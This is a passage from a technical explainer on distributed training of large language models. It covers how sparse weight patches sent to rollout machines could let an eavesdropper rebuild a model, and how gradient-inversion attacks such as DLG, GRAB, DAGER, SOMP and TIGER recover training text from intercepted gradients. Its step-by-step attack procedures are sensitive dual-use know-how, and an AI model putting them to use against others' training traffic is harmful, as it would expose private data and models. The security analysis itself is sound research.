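AdamW's steps are much smaller than this. AdamW divides the average of a weight's recent gradients by the square root of the average of their squares, so a weight with a steady gradient moves by about the learning rate γ, however large the gradient is. Miahi and Belilovsky used γ = 0.000003 in most of their experiments. At this rate, a weight of 0.012 needs about 20 steps in the same direction to move from one 16-bit value to the next. Every step changes the master copy, but the rounded copy usually stays the same. If the gradient keeps changing sign, the steps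 partly cancel and the rounded value changes even less often.

As a rule of thumb, rounding hides a single step if the step is smaller than about 1/256 of the weight:

|Δw| < |w| / 256

With steps of size γ, this covers every weight larger than 256γ, or about 0.00077. About 96% of weights were larger than that in the models Miahi and Belilovsky examined. A sudden change in the gradient can produce a bigger step, but never more than √((1 − β₁)/(1 − β₂)) times γ, where β₁ and β₂ set how slowly AdamW's two averages decay. With their settings, the limit is 3.2γ, which is still too small to move a typical weight from the middle of its rounding interval to a new 16-bit value.

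They then trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights for 400 steps each. On average, about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change in a given step, and more than 98% stayed the same even in the steps that changed the most weights. Almost all the gradients were nonzero, so zero gradients don't explain why most weights stayed the same.

Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRL-Sync*, tested the rounding explanation more directly by comparing number formats in a run with a 30-billion-weight model. As the explanation predicts, the share of weights that changed between synchronizations was smaller in coarser formats: more than 99% for the 32-bit master weights, 2.4% in FP16, 0.61% in BF16, which is also 16-bit but has coarser steps, and 0.07% in the 8-bit format FP8.

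The effect depends on the low learning rates used in reinforcement learning. Typical pretraining rates are 100 to 1,000 times higher, so pretraining updates change far more of the 16-bit weights. Developers cannot easily raise the rate in reinforcement learning, because training became unstable at learning rates above about 0.000005 in Miahi and Belilovsky's tests.

### How much a patch contains

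A patch lists the positions of the changed weights and their new values. To make one, the trainer compares the old and new 16-bit copies bit by bit. It then sorts the positions, stores the gaps between them instead of the full positions, and compresses the result. The rollout machine writes the new values into its own copy. The process is lossless, so this copy then matches the trainer's new 16-bit copy exactly.

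Hu and colleagues calculate the patch's size from the share ρ of the model's N weights that has changed. Each changed weight takes 2 bytes for its value and 4 for its position, so the patch takes 6ρN bytes, compared with 2N for the full model. That makes it 1/(3ρ) times smaller, or 33 times smaller if 1% of the weights have changed. Storing the gaps between positions and compressing the values makes the patch 60 to 101 times smaller for their four models, which have 8 to 671 billion weights.

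Miahi and Belilovsky tested their system, PULSE, over the public internet with a 7-billion-weight model. The trainer sent a patch about every six minutes, covering up to eight training steps. Patches averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model. In *RL over Commodity Networks*, Ruan, Luo and colleagues (2026) present a similar system, SparrowRL, which they ran across up to four regions in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. For an 8-billion-weight model, it cut the size of transfers by a factor of 79. The share of changed weights barely depended on the learning algorithm (0.93–1.06% for three algorithms), but it varied between models, from 0.96% for Qwen3-8B to 2.56% for Llama3-8B. It was 1.85% for a model with 72 billion weights.

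Widely available training software now includes the method. THUDM's *Delta Weight Sync* documents its use in slime, mainly when trainers and rollout machines are in different data centers. verl's *Delta Weight Sync* (2026) reports that 1–3% of the model's bytes change per step in models with up to 72 billion weights. For the largest model, patches cut the time per update from 36.9 to 12.0 seconds. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* gives figures for a model with a 1,024-gibibyte full checkpoint.

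| Source | Model | Weights changed | Full copy | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miahi and Belilovsky | 7 billion weights | About 1% per step or less | 14 GB | 108 MB, for up to 8 steps |
| Ruan and colleagues | 8 billion | 0.96% | 16 GB | About 200 MB |
| Hu and colleagues | 30 billion | 0.61% | About 60 GB | About 600 MB |
| THUDM | 355 billion | About 3% | 710 GB at 16 bits | About 5 GB |
| Hu and colleagues | 671 billion | 0.77% | 1,342 GB | 31 GB before compression |
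| Fireworks AI | About 1 trillion | Under 2% | 1,024 GiB | 20.3 GiB |

THUDM's two figures are inconsistent. Storing 3% of 355 billion weights at 16 bits each would take 21 gigabytes, not counting their positions, so a 5-gigabyte patch implies that fewer than 1% changed.

### Overwriting and adding

Suppose a weight changes from 0.50 to 0.52, and an eavesdropper's copy has the wrong value, 0.40. A value patch contains the new value, 0.52, so applying it corrects the copy. An additive difference contains only the change, +0.02, so applying it takes the copy to 0.42, which is still wrong by 0.10. DiLoCo's pseudo-gradients work like additive differences, so an error in the eavesdropper's starting weights lasts until the end of the run.

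The distinction also matters to developers because rounding errors can build up when a rollout machine adds a long series of differences, so its weights slowly drift from the trainer's. Miahi and Belilovsky chose to send values instead of differences for this reason. THUDM also sends values and notes that its rollout machines never need a fresh full copy to correct drift.

NVIDIA's *Remote Sparse-Delta vLLM Refit* uses a third format by default. The patch marks which bits of each changed weight differ between the old and new versions, and the receiver flips those bits. Flipping bits involves no rounding, so the result is exact if the receiver starts with the right weights. But a wrong bit in an eavesdropper's copy stays wrong, just as an error does with additive differences. For some parts of a model, NVIDIA's software has to send the new values instead.

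### One snapshot and every later patch

An eavesdropper who has one full snapshot and every later patch can reconstruct each version of the model exactly as the rollout machines had it. This takes less guesswork than adding up pseudo-gradients because it does not require the optimizer's settings. Patches in Hu and colleagues' system and in NVIDIA's also contain the name and shape of each block of weights, which shows where every number belongs. The eavesdropper gets the 16-bit model without the master copy or AdamW's averages, so they can run the model or train it further but cannot resume the original run exactly.

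Many systems send the snapshot over the same route as the patches. verl's first synchronization contains all the weights. PULSE publishes a full checkpoint every 50 steps so that new rollout machines can join. Fireworks AI's *Why Building Mega Clusters Is Wrong* gives an example with a full snapshot every 25 steps. This is consistent with the company's report that patches reduced traffic between regions by about 94% over 50 steps, which is the reduction that two full snapshots and 48 patches would produce. Someone who starts recording such a system's traffic at any point has the complete model within 25 steps.

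If the run starts from an openly published model, the eavesdropper can download the starting snapshot and needs to intercept only the patches. The experiments with PULSE, SparrowRL and SparseRL-Sync all used published models, such as Qwen and Llama. One hundred PULSE patches, covering about ten hours of training, add up to 10.8 gigabytes, less than a single full copy of the model. Each PULSE patch also includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the complete weights that should result. To check a guess about the starting model, an eavesdropper can apply the first patch to it, compute the hash and see whether it matches.

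Patches reveal much less if the starting model is private and never crosses the link. In NVIDIA's system, for example, both clusters load the same checkpoint before the run, and the software sends only changes from then on. Its servers do not encrypt these changes, so NVIDIA tells users to run the servers on a trusted or encrypted network. Even value patches would reveal only part of such a model, because training keeps changing many of the same weights. In Hu and colleagues' 30-billion-weight model, about three quarters of the positions in the eleventh patch had already appeared in earlier ones. Miahi and Belilovsky cite earlier research in which reinforcement learning changed a total of only 5–30% of a model's weights. At that rate, a complete set of patches would leave at least 70% of the weights unknown.

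## How is training data recovered from a gradient?

During pretraining, the sites do not send each other the text they train on. Researchers long assumed that sharing gradients kept training data private, until Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed whole images and sentences from gradients in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019). In this attack, called gradient inversion, the attacker searches for training examples that would have produced the observed gradient.

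### The input inside the gradient

In the earlier model with one weight, where w = 1, x = 3 and y = 6, the gradient of −18 does not determine the training example, even for someone who knows w. Now let the model predict w·x + b, where the bias b is a second trainable number, currently 0. The gradient then has two entries:

for w: 2x(wx + b − y) = −18

for b: 2(wx + b − y) = −6

The first entry is x times the second, so dividing one by the other gives x = 3. This step does not use w or b. Someone who knows w and b can also find the right answer from the second entry: 2(3 − y) = −6, so y = 6.

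Language models consist mostly of linear layers, which do the same thing with longer lists of numbers. A linear layer multiplies a list of inputs x by a table of weights W to get a list of outputs z = xW. Let e = ∂L/∂z be the output error, which gives the effect of each output on the model's error L. The weight W_ij connects input i to output j. Raising it by a small amount raises z_j by x_i times that amount, so by the chain rule

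∂L/∂W_ij = x_i · e_j

The layer's gradient is therefore a multiplication table of the inputs and the output errors, which mathematicians call an outer product. For x = (2, −1, 3) and e = (0.5, −0.2) it looks like this:

| | Output 1 (error 0.5) | Output 2 (error −0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 (value 2) | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Input 2 (value −1) | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Input 3 (value 3) | 1.5 | −0.6 |

The attacker sees only the six numbers inside the table. Each column is a multiple of x, so either one gives the proportions of the input, 2 : −1 : 3. The scale remains unknown, because an input twice as large with errors half as large would produce the same gradient. If the layer has biases, their gradient is e, and the attacker can divide a column by the matching error to get x exactly.

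For text, the proportions are usually enough to identify a token. A language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens and an embedding table with a row of numbers for each one. In GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the table has about 50,000 rows of 768 numbers. An attacker who has the table can find the token by looking for the row with the same proportions.

A real gradient mixes many tokens. If X is a table with one row for each token's inputs and Z is the matching table of outputs, the gradient is

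∂L/∂W = Xᵀ · ∂L/∂Z

With more than one token, the gradient is the sum of all the tokens' outer products, so its columns are not multiples of a single input. Some attacks separate the sum by adjusting a guess at the training data until its gradient matches the observed one. Others use the structure of the sum to test which tokens it contains.

### Adjusting a guess

The method that Zhu and colleagues introduced, DLG, needs the model's weights and an observed gradient g. It has four steps:

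1. The attacker fills a dummy input x′ and a dummy label y′ (a guess at the right answer) with random numbers.
2. The attacker runs the model on them and computes the dummy gradient g′.
3. The attacker measures the distance between the two gradients, D = ‖g′ − g‖², which is the sum of the squared differences over all entries.
4. The attacker computes how D depends on x′ and y′, changes both to make D smaller, and returns to step 2.

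This procedure holds the weights fixed and adjusts the data, the reverse of ordinary training. Step 4 takes the derivative of a derivative, so the model has to be smooth. Zhu and colleagues modified their image classifier, ResNet-56, for this reason.

Recovering text takes an extra step because a token cannot change by a small amount. The attacker adjusts the embeddings instead, then matches each one to the token with the nearest embedding. Zhu and colleagues tried this on BERT, a language model that learns by filling in masked words, with three passages from a conference website. In one attempt, which started from random tokens, the words "annual conference" appeared after 20 iterations, and after 30 the result matched the original sentence apart from capital letters and spacing.

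A batch is harder to recover than a single example. The order of the examples does not affect the gradient, so a batch of N examples has N! equally good solutions, and the search has trouble settling on one. Zhu and colleagues got it to converge by updating one example at a time, but larger batches still took more iterations.

Later attacks changed the measure of distance. In 2020, Geiping and colleagues used the cosine distance, which compares only the directions of the two gradients:

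D = 1 − (g′ · g) / (‖g′‖ ‖g‖)

Comparing only the gradients' directions ignores their length, which depends heavily on how well the model already handles an example. TAG, a 2021 attack on language models by Deng and colleagues, added the absolute differences between the gradients to the squared differences.

These searches often recover the right words in the wrong order, because a token's identity affects the gradient more than its position does. LAMP, which Balunović and colleagues published in 2022, therefore alternates between adjusting the embeddings and reordering the tokens. It favors candidates whose gradients closely match the intercepted one and to which a separate language model assigns high probability.

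*Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (Feng, Chegne and colleagues, 2024) presents GRAB, an attack developed for conditions that earlier tests had avoided. The most important is dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units of the model at each training step so that the model does not rely too much on any of them. Dropout changes the gradient, and the attacker does not know which units were off. GRAB therefore treats the pattern of active units as another unknown and adjusts it together with the embeddings and labels. To order the tokens, it tries each recovered token at each position in turn and keeps the four best versions of the sentence. It alternates between ordering the tokens and running 2,000 steps of adjustment, up to five times.

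Studies of text recovery mostly report ROUGE scores, which run from 0 to 100. ROUGE-1 measures how many single words or tokens the original and the reconstruction share, ROUGE-2 measures how many neighboring pairs they share, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence that appears in the same order in both. Feng and colleagues attacked a BERT model with 110 million weights while it was learning to judge the grammar of sentences of five to nine words. With one sentence per batch and dropout on, their GRAB attack scored 87.7 on ROUGE-1, against 75.9 for the better version of LAMP. GRAB scored only 64.3 on ROUGE-2, so it still got much of the word order wrong.

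### Testing which tokens are in the gradient

*DAGER* (2024) presents an attack that can recover whole batches of text exactly. It relies on the gradient being a sum of outer products, which makes every column of the gradient a weighted sum of the inputs. If the output errors are varied enough, every input is also a weighted sum of the columns, which means the inputs lie in the columns' span.

To see how this helps, add a second token to the example above, with input (1, 1, 0) and output error (0.1, 0.4). The gradient is now the sum of two outer products, and its columns are

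(1.1, −0.4, 1.5) and (0, 0.6, −0.6)

Neither column is a multiple of either input. But in both of them, the first number equals the sum of the other two. Every weighted sum of the columns has the same property, so both inputs must have it as well. The attacker can now go through the vocabulary:

| Token | Embedding | Sum of second and third numbers | In the span? |
|---|---|---|---|
| river | (2, −1, 3) | 2 | Yes |
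| bank | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | Yes |
| loan | (1, 2, 1) | 3 | No |
| tree | (0, 1, 2) | 3 | No |
| boat | (3, 1, 1) | 2 | No |

With only three numbers per embedding, a wrong token's embedding could easily lie in the span by chance. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a random vector of that length has practically no chance of lying in the span, as long as the batch contains fewer tokens than an embedding has numbers.

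DAGER applies this test to a linear layer in the model's first attention layer (attention is the mechanism by which a token's representation takes in information from other tokens). Rounding errors mean that even the right tokens are never exactly in the span, so the attacker measures the distance from each candidate z to the nearest point in it,

d(z) = ‖z − proj(z)‖

and accepts the token if d is below a threshold. In models that add a token's position to its embedding, the attacker tests every token at every position. In others, such as Llama, this first test gives only the set of tokens in the batch.

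The second attention layer then reveals the order. GPT and Llama models are decoders, in which each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The attacker can therefore rebuild a sentence from left to right:

1. Start with a token that could open a sentence.
2. Append each of the recovered tokens in turn.
3. Run each of these short sequences through the first block of the model.
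4. Keep the sequences whose result lies in the span of the second attention layer's gradient, and extend those further.

Wrong continuations usually fail immediately, so the attacker does not have to try every possible sentence. One test with GPT-2 used a batch of 32 sentences, totaling 391 tokens. The first layer's gradient cut the candidates for the opening tokens from about 50,000 to fewer than 300, and the second layer's gradient narrowed them to exactly the 32 correct ones.

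DAGER performed far better than earlier attacks. On eight sentences from film reviews with GPT-2, its ROUGE-1 score was 100, while LAMP's was 6.8. On a single passage of 512 tokens, the scores were 100 and 10.1. DAGER also scored 99.7 on batches of 128 sentences with a Llama 2 model of 7 billion weights, although each batch took more than two hours. When a model is trained to predict the next token, DAGER cannot recover the last token of each sequence, because that token is used only as an answer, not as an input.

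BERT is an encoder, in which every token's representation depends on the whole sentence, so the attacker has to test complete sentences instead of building them up. With eight sentences per batch, DAGER's ROUGE-1 scores on BERT fell to between 37 and 74, depending on the dataset. Most large language models are decoders, so this difficulty does little to protect them.

### Longer texts and less precise gradients

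When a batch contains several long texts, DAGER starts to mix them up. It may repeat plausible words or continue one text with the words of another. Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, address this with a search in three stages:

1. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and each has its own slice of the gradient. The attacker scores every token by how well it fits the slices and how consistently it does so, then keeps a pool of the best ones. For batches of 16 texts or more, the pool has 3,200 tokens.
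2. The attacker builds candidate texts from the pool, favoring those that fit the second layer's gradient and read fluently.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of each candidate and looks for a small set whose weighted sum reproduces the observed gradient.

In the third stage, the attacker picks the candidate whose gradient is best aligned with the observed one, subtracts that candidate's contribution, and then picks the candidate that best fits what remains. After each choice, the attacker recalculates the weights of all the texts chosen so far. The search ends when there are as many chosen texts as there are in the batch, or when almost none of the observed gradient remains. In Li and Li's tests, removing this stage weakened the attack the most.

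Li and Li tested SOMP on film reviews of up to 512 tokens with GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. With eight reviews per batch, SOMP's ROUGE-1 score was 88.4, compared with 69.3 for DAGER. With 16, SOMP scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6. Li and Li label the scores for 16 reviews ROUGE-L, but their figures under that label for four and eight reviews match the ROUGE-2 scores in their appendix, so it is unclear which measure they used, though SOMP's lead is large either way. The attack also worked on the newer Qwen3-8B in five languages, with scores for batches of 16 ranging from 72.8 in French to 84.4 in Chinese.

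*TIGER* (Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues, 2026) combines the span test with the older idea of adjusting a guess. DAGER accepts or rejects each token according to its distance from the span. In TIGER, the attacker starts from a random embedding and gradually reduces this distance, using the gradients of the first 15 layers together. For a decoder, the attacker does this one token at a time, with 500 random starting points and 3,000 steps from each, then picks the closest token in the vocabulary. The attack could recover the same first token for every sentence in a batch, so it penalizes first tokens that resemble those already found.

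On Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights, TIGER had a ROUGE-1 score of 92.2 for eight sequences of 16 tokens, slightly ahead of DAGER's 85.8. TIGER has a larger advantage when gradients are imprecise, as they often are in intercepted traffic because sites commonly send them as 16-bit numbers. With four sequences and gradients in the 16-bit format BF16, TIGER scored 94.5 and DAGER scored zero. TIGER also works when gradients contain small amounts of added noise that make DAGER fail.

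Kalikman and colleagues' result for DAGER needs some caution, because *DAGER* itself reports scores above 99 for two Llama 3 models at 16 bits, one of them with 70 billion weights. Their test accepted a token in the first layer only if its distance from the span was below 0.00001. Rounding to BF16 can change a number by up to 1 part in 256, so a threshold this strict can reject correct tokens. A looser threshold might have restored part of DAGER's performance.

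TIGER also works on encoders, though less well. On EmbeddingGemma, which has 300 million weights, it scored 60.3 for 16 sequences of 16 tokens, compared with 23.3 for LAMP. For a single sequence of 256 tokens, it found most of the words but put many in the wrong places, scoring 64.5 on ROUGE-1 but only 26.5 on ROUGE-L.

The table gives ROUGE-1 scores unless it states otherwise. The tests used different texts and conditions, so the scores do not rank the attacks.

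| Source | Model | Texts per batch | Length of each text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues (GRAB) | BERT, 110 million weights | 1 | 5–9 words | 87.7 |
| Feng and colleagues (GRAB) | BERT, 110 million weights | 32 | 5–9 words | 54.9 |
| *DAGER* | GPT-2 | 1 | 512 tokens | 100 |
| *DAGER* | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 128 | Mostly 14–27 words | 99.7 |
| Li and Li (SOMP) | GPT-J, 6 billion weights | 16 | Up to 512 tokens | 76.4 (labeled ROUGE-L) |
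| Kalikman and colleagues (TIGER) | Gemma 3, 4 billion weights | 8 | 16 tokens | 92.2 |

### The attacker needs the weights first

All of these experiments make the attacker's task easier. The attacker knows the architecture and the exact current weights, and sees one participant's gradient from one batch. In many of the experiments, the attacker also knows the labels, dropout is off and the batch is small.

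The biggest obstacle for an eavesdropper between training sites is getting the model's weights. *Mitigating Gradient Inversion Risks in Language Models via Token Obfuscation* (2026), a paper on defenses, describes the usual attacker as someone who intercepts a participant's messages to the server and has full knowledge of the model's architecture and weights. Feng and colleagues make the same assumption. It is reasonable in federated learning, because someone who taps the connection to the server in both directions gets both the weights and the gradients.

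Zhu and colleagues note that participants in distributed training share the model and its weights by default. An outsider who taps a run that exchanges only gradients or pseudo-gradients has to obtain the weights before recovering any text, either by adding the recorded updates to the starting weights or by intercepting a full copy. If the developer keeps the starting weights secret and never sends a full copy over the link, the outsider cannot carry out these attacks.

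That protection may not last. An eavesdropper who has stored the traffic can wait for the weights to become available and then attack old gradients. Replaying the traffic from the right starting weights gives the weights at every later step, so the eavesdropper can match each recorded gradient with the weights that produced it. If the developer publishes the model as it stood at the end of a DiLoCo run, the eavesdropper can also undo the outer steps one at a time to get the weights at the start of every recorded round. A run that continues from a published model has no such protection at the start, because its starting weights are public.

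The attacks differ in how much of the model they need. DLG, LAMP and GRAB compute a complete dummy gradient, so they need all the weights. The standard form of TIGER uses the first 15 layers. DAGER needs only the embedding table and the first block of the model, so an eavesdropper could use it after rebuilding only those parts.

Without the embedding table, the eavesdropper can still calculate the span of the inputs from the first layer's gradient, but cannot tell which words these inputs represent. Another leak requires no weights. A model uses only the embedding table rows for the tokens in a batch, so only those rows have a nonzero gradient. Zhu and colleagues describe this as an older, "shallow" form of leakage, because it reveals which words occurred but not their order. To use it, an eavesdropper needs to know which row belongs to which token, and the tokenizer that determines this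 is often public. The leak disappears if the developer freezes the embedding table. It is much less informative if the batch contains most of the vocabulary, or if the model also uses the table to produce its output, since every row then has a gradient.

The published experiments do not show how well the attacks work with slightly wrong weights, such as a copy that retains 5% of an initial error. DAGER would probably be affected most, because errors in the embedding table would move the right tokens away from the span. Rounding errors cause a similar mismatch by shifting the span.

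### How much the other assumptions matter

Knowing the labels helps an attacker less than early work suggested. An attacker using GRAB can start with random labels and adjust them together with the text. Feng and colleagues compared this attacker with one who knew every label and the exact length of every sentence. For batches of 2 to 32 sentences, the ROUGE-1 scores differed by no more than 2.5 points, and the attacker with less information sometimes did better. That attacker still knew the length of the longest sentence in the batch, but it is easy to try the possible values for a single length.

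In most language-model training, the labels are the text itself, shifted by one token. LAMP assumes that the attacker knows the labels, which would give away the text, so Kalikman and colleagues could not use it in its original form on a decoder. They tried a version without labels, but it recovered nothing, even from a single sequence. DAGER and TIGER do not need labels, because they use the span of the inputs rather than the full gradient. SOMP computes its candidates' gradients with a fixed substitute label, and Li and Li report that this has a negligible effect on the ranking. TIGER does require the number of sequences and their lengths. Pretraining often packs text into sequences of a fixed length, which would make these easier to guess.

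Dropout seriously hinders attackers only if they ignore it. On RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT with 355 million weights, GRAB scored 7.1 when it didn't estimate the dropout pattern and 74.1 when it did. Raising the dropout rate is not a practical defense. When Feng and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 0.4, the model became useless at its task, but GRAB still recovered much of the text. Many developers of large language models don't use dropout in pretraining, so attackers don't face this problem there.

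An attacker also needs to check the result without seeing the original text. They can do this by computing the gradient of the reconstructed text and comparing it with the intercepted gradient. A near-perfect match is strong evidence that the reconstruction is correct, because a different text would have to produce almost the same values in millions or billions of entries. A partial match is less useful because it does not show which of the recovered words are right. Feng and colleagues list this as a limitation of GRAB.

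The assumption that an eavesdropper sees a single participant's gradient is harder to satisfy between training sites, because each message from a site already combines the gradients of all its machines. In DiLoCo, each message also combines hundreds of training steps. Feng and colleagues point out that summing the gradients of m participants with b examples each is equivalent to training on one batch of m × b examples. When gradients are sent at every step, the eavesdropper therefore has to recover text from a single, very large batch. GRAB's ROUGE-1 score fell from 87.7 for a batch of one sentence to 39.7 for a batch of 128, and none of the tests of GRAB, DAGER, SOMP or TIGER used more than 128 texts per batch.

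## Do large batches, many workers and long local training stop data recovery?

A single training step of a large language model can process several million tokens, and a DiLoCo message combines hundreds of such steps. The text attacks described so far handled at most 128 passages at a time. DAGER, the most exact of them, has a mathematical limit that a large run exceeds many times over. The traffic can still leak more limited information, including which rare tokens the batch contained and which strings the model has memorized.

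### The rank limit

The rank of a table of numbers is the smallest number of its columns whose weighted sums give all the others. In a layer's gradient, every column is a weighted sum of the inputs of the b tokens in the batch, so

rank(∂L/∂W) ≤ b

*SPEAR* (2024), which presents an exact attack on batches of images, proves this bound and uses it to work out, from the rank, how many inputs a small batch contained. The rank also cannot exceed the layer's width d, the number of values in each input.

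DAGER's span test works only while b is smaller than d. Once b reaches d, the columns can span the whole space of possible inputs, in which case every token in the vocabulary passes.

In the earlier example with three-number embeddings, "river" and "bank" passed the test because the first number in each is the sum of the other two. Suppose the batch also contains "loan" (1, 2, 1), which breaks this pattern, and the layer has a third output. The three inputs then span all of three-dimensional space, so "tree" and "boat" also pass the test, although neither is in the batch.

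Large language models have layers about 10,000 values wide. A batch of 4 million tokens is 400 times that limit. If two sites share the batch equally, each site's total still covers 2 million tokens, 200 times the limit.

Li and Li saw DAGER weaken as the gradient approached full rank. The attack still worked well on one long film review, so length alone did not prevent recovery. On GPT-J, DAGER scored 84.8 with 16 short sentences from a grammar dataset and 31.6 with 16 reviews. The older attacks, GRAB and LAMP, scored below 1 on the reviews.

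Text can still be recovered from a full-rank gradient. Li and Li's own attack, SOMP, recovered some meaningful text from 128 reviews, which together contain far more than 4,096 tokens, the width of GPT-J. This works because SOMP uses the span only to rank candidates and then compares complete gradients.

A simple size comparison suggests that even a very large batch produces a nearly unique gradient. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, each token takes 17 bits, so 4 million tokens take 8.5 megabytes. The gradient of a model with a trillion weights takes 2 terabytes at 16 bits per number. The obstacle is finding the right combination of millions of tokens. DAGER's running time on GPT-2 already rose from 61 seconds for one review to 1,127 seconds for 16.

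### Small gradients stay inside the site

Each copy of the model at a site might process a single sequence of 8,000 tokens before adding its gradient to the site's total. The span test could work on that copy's gradient, since 8,000 is below a width of 10,000. But hierarchical all-reduce sends only each site's total over the long link, so the eavesdropper never sees the individual copies' gradients.

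A plain ring all-reduce would lose this protection. All the machines pass partial sums around one circle, and each machine starts the sum for a different slice of the weights. In every training step, the last machine before the long link would therefore send its own slice over the link before any other machine had added to it. The next slice to cross would contain two machines' gradients, the one after that three, and so on. Developers avoid this arrangement over long distances because it is slow.

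### Exact recovery fails well before the limit

The attack in *SPEAR* works on layers followed by a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. This makes about half of the output errors zero, and the attacker tries random combinations of the gradient's rows until this pattern of zeros appears. The number of tries roughly doubles with each additional input. The paper's formula gives about 180,000 tries for 16 inputs and 3 × 10³⁰ for 100.

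In practice, the attack recovered batches of up to about 25 images exactly. On a network 200 units wide, with a limit of 2 billion tries, its success rate fell from 99% for batches of 20 images to 63% for batches of 24. When a rough reconstruction from an older image attack guided the search, the attack recovered six out of ten batches of 100 images on a network 2,000 units wide, and more than 97 of the 100 components in each of the other four.

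*SPEAR++* (2025) replaces the random tries with an optimization method that searches directly for the pattern of zeros. The table shows the share of batches it recovered almost perfectly.

| Layer width | Reliable recovery | Larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 95% at 20 images | 25% at 30 |
| 1,000 | 100% at 65 images | 41% at 100, none at 150 |
| 4,000 | 100% at 150 images | 7% at 210 |

The rank limit would allow batches almost as large as the layer's width, but the attack broke down at 15% of the width in the narrowest network and about 5% in the widest. Making the layer 20 times wider raised the reliable batch size only about sevenfold, so wider models help this attacker less than the rank limit alone suggests. The attack also depends on exact zeros, which the smoother activation functions in many current language models, including Llama and Gemma, rarely produce.

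### What many local steps do to the attacks

If a site takes plain gradient steps, its pseudo-gradient is a sum of gradients, so the rank limit applies to all the tokens in the round together. A round of 100 steps with 2 million tokens each contains 200 million tokens, which is 20,000 times a model width of 10,000.

AdamW disrupts the span test even when the batch is tiny, because it rescales each entry separately. With only "river" and "bank" in the batch, the gradient's columns were (1.1, −0.4, 1.5) and (0, 0.6, −0.6). In its first step, AdamW divides each entry by its own size, which turns the columns into (1, −1, 1) and (0, 1, −1). In any weighted sum of these columns, the second and third numbers add up to zero. The vectors for "river" and "bank" don't have this property, so the test wrongly rejects both tokens.

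Other attacks do not need the span. Dimitrov and colleagues published one in 2022 that simulates the local training. The attacker guesses the data, runs all the local steps on the guess, and adjusts it until the simulated weights match the real ones. The attacker needs to know the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. The attack also takes a lot of memory, because the attacker has to trace the effect of each guess through every step.

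Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023), in *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, found a shortcut. They treat the whole update as if it were one gradient, computed at a model somewhere between the old weights and the new ones:

θ̂ = αθ_before + (1 − α)θ_after, with α between 0 and 1

The attacker adjusts α and the guessed data together until the gradient at θ̂ points in the same direction as the update. For a model with only two weights, a suitable point exists under fairly general conditions. The gradient at the start of training points to one side of the straight line between the two models, and the gradient at the end points to the other side, so somewhere in between the gradient runs along the line. Large models have far more dimensions, but in the paper's tests more than 90% of the gradients' length lay in a single plane.

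Zhu, Yao and Blaschko tested their shortcut on small four-layer image classifiers. They measured quality by PSNR, a score for how closely the recovered pixels match the originals, and considered images below 18 visibly corrupted. For 50 small color photos and 250 local steps, the shortcut scored 18.3 and ordinary gradient inversion scored 12.1. The simulation attack would have needed 102 gigabytes of GPU memory, more than they had. On handwritten characters, where they could run the simulation attack, it scored 20.3 and the shortcut scored 20.1.

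Those 250 steps were 50 passes over the same 50 images. A site in a pretraining run trains on mostly new text at every step, so the number of unknown examples grows with the number of steps. When Zhu, Yao and Blaschko raised the number of images from 50 to 200, reconstructions got worse for every method, and they note that no existing attack could recover a few hundred. They used plain gradient descent and left open whether the shortcut works with optimizers like Adam.

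In their experiments, the simulation attack usually matched the real update more closely than the shortcut did, even when its images were worse. Different data can evidently lead from the same starting weights to nearly the same final weights. A close match therefore gives the attacker weaker evidence of a correct reconstruction after many steps than after one.

### Attacks under more realistic conditions

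Wang, Hugh and Li argue in *More than Enough is Too Much* (2023) that earlier experiments overstated the danger of gradient inversion. Real participants in federated learning usually take many local steps and use momentum, weight decay and changing learning rates, which make it hard to recover a gradient from an update. Labels are also harder to estimate when many examples share the same label.

Wang and colleagues also found that several attacks gained an advantage by initializing the model with random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. PyTorch's default range depends on layer size and is only about ±0.036 for a layer with 768 inputs. When they ran the original DLG attack on single images, the wide range sometimes produced a clear picture, depending on the random starting guess. The default range left a lot of noise, and images recovered from a trained model were hardly recognizable.

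This is good evidence against attacks that start from a random image and adjust it, but weaker evidence against attacks that use the structure of the gradient. DAGER succeeded on trained language models, and training made one of the hardest cases in *SPEAR* easier. Before training, recovering the inputs to a network's fifth layer took 70 minutes per batch and succeeded 83% of the time. After 5,000 training steps, it took less than a minute and succeeded more than 95% of the time.

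*Federated Learning Nodes Can Reconstruct Peers' Image Data* (Wilson, Yue and colleagues, 2024) studies an attacker who sees only combined updates. The attacker is a participant who subtracts one version of the shared model from the next to get the average update of everyone who trained in that round. Between two and eight participants each trained on 16 images for three local steps, so the attacker had to separate 32 to 128 images. Many of the reconstructed images were recognizable, but quality fell with more participants and larger batches.

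The conditions favored the attacker. The networks were small and untrained, and the attacker knew the labels and the total number of images. Wilson and colleagues used image generators to sharpen the raw reconstructions, which measured 32 × 32 pixels. One of their two sharpening methods is designed only to produce a realistic picture of the same kind of object, so the fine details in its output are not recovered data.

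The attacker in this study treats all participants as a single one. Wilson and colleagues show that the expected error from this simplification is proportional to

γ²τ(τ − 1)(K − 1) / N

where γ is the learning rate, τ the number of local steps, K the number of participants and N the total number of images. With everything else equal, going from 3 steps to 500 multiplies the error by about 42,000. (The derivation assumes small changes in the weights, so over 500 steps this is only a rough guide.) An eavesdropper between two sites can avoid this particular error by attacking one site's pseudo-gradient at a time. The machines within a site exchange gradients at every step, so the site behaves like one participant, and with K = 1 the error is zero. The eavesdropper still has to separate all the examples that the site used during the round.

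| Update | Model | Different examples | Local steps | Local optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, Yao and Blaschko, main tests | Image classifier with four layers | 10–50 images | 10–250 | Plain gradient descent |
| Wilson and colleagues | Small image classifiers | 32–128 images | 3 | Plain gradient descent |
| A DiLoCo round of the size described above | Large language model | 200 million tokens | 100 | AdamW |

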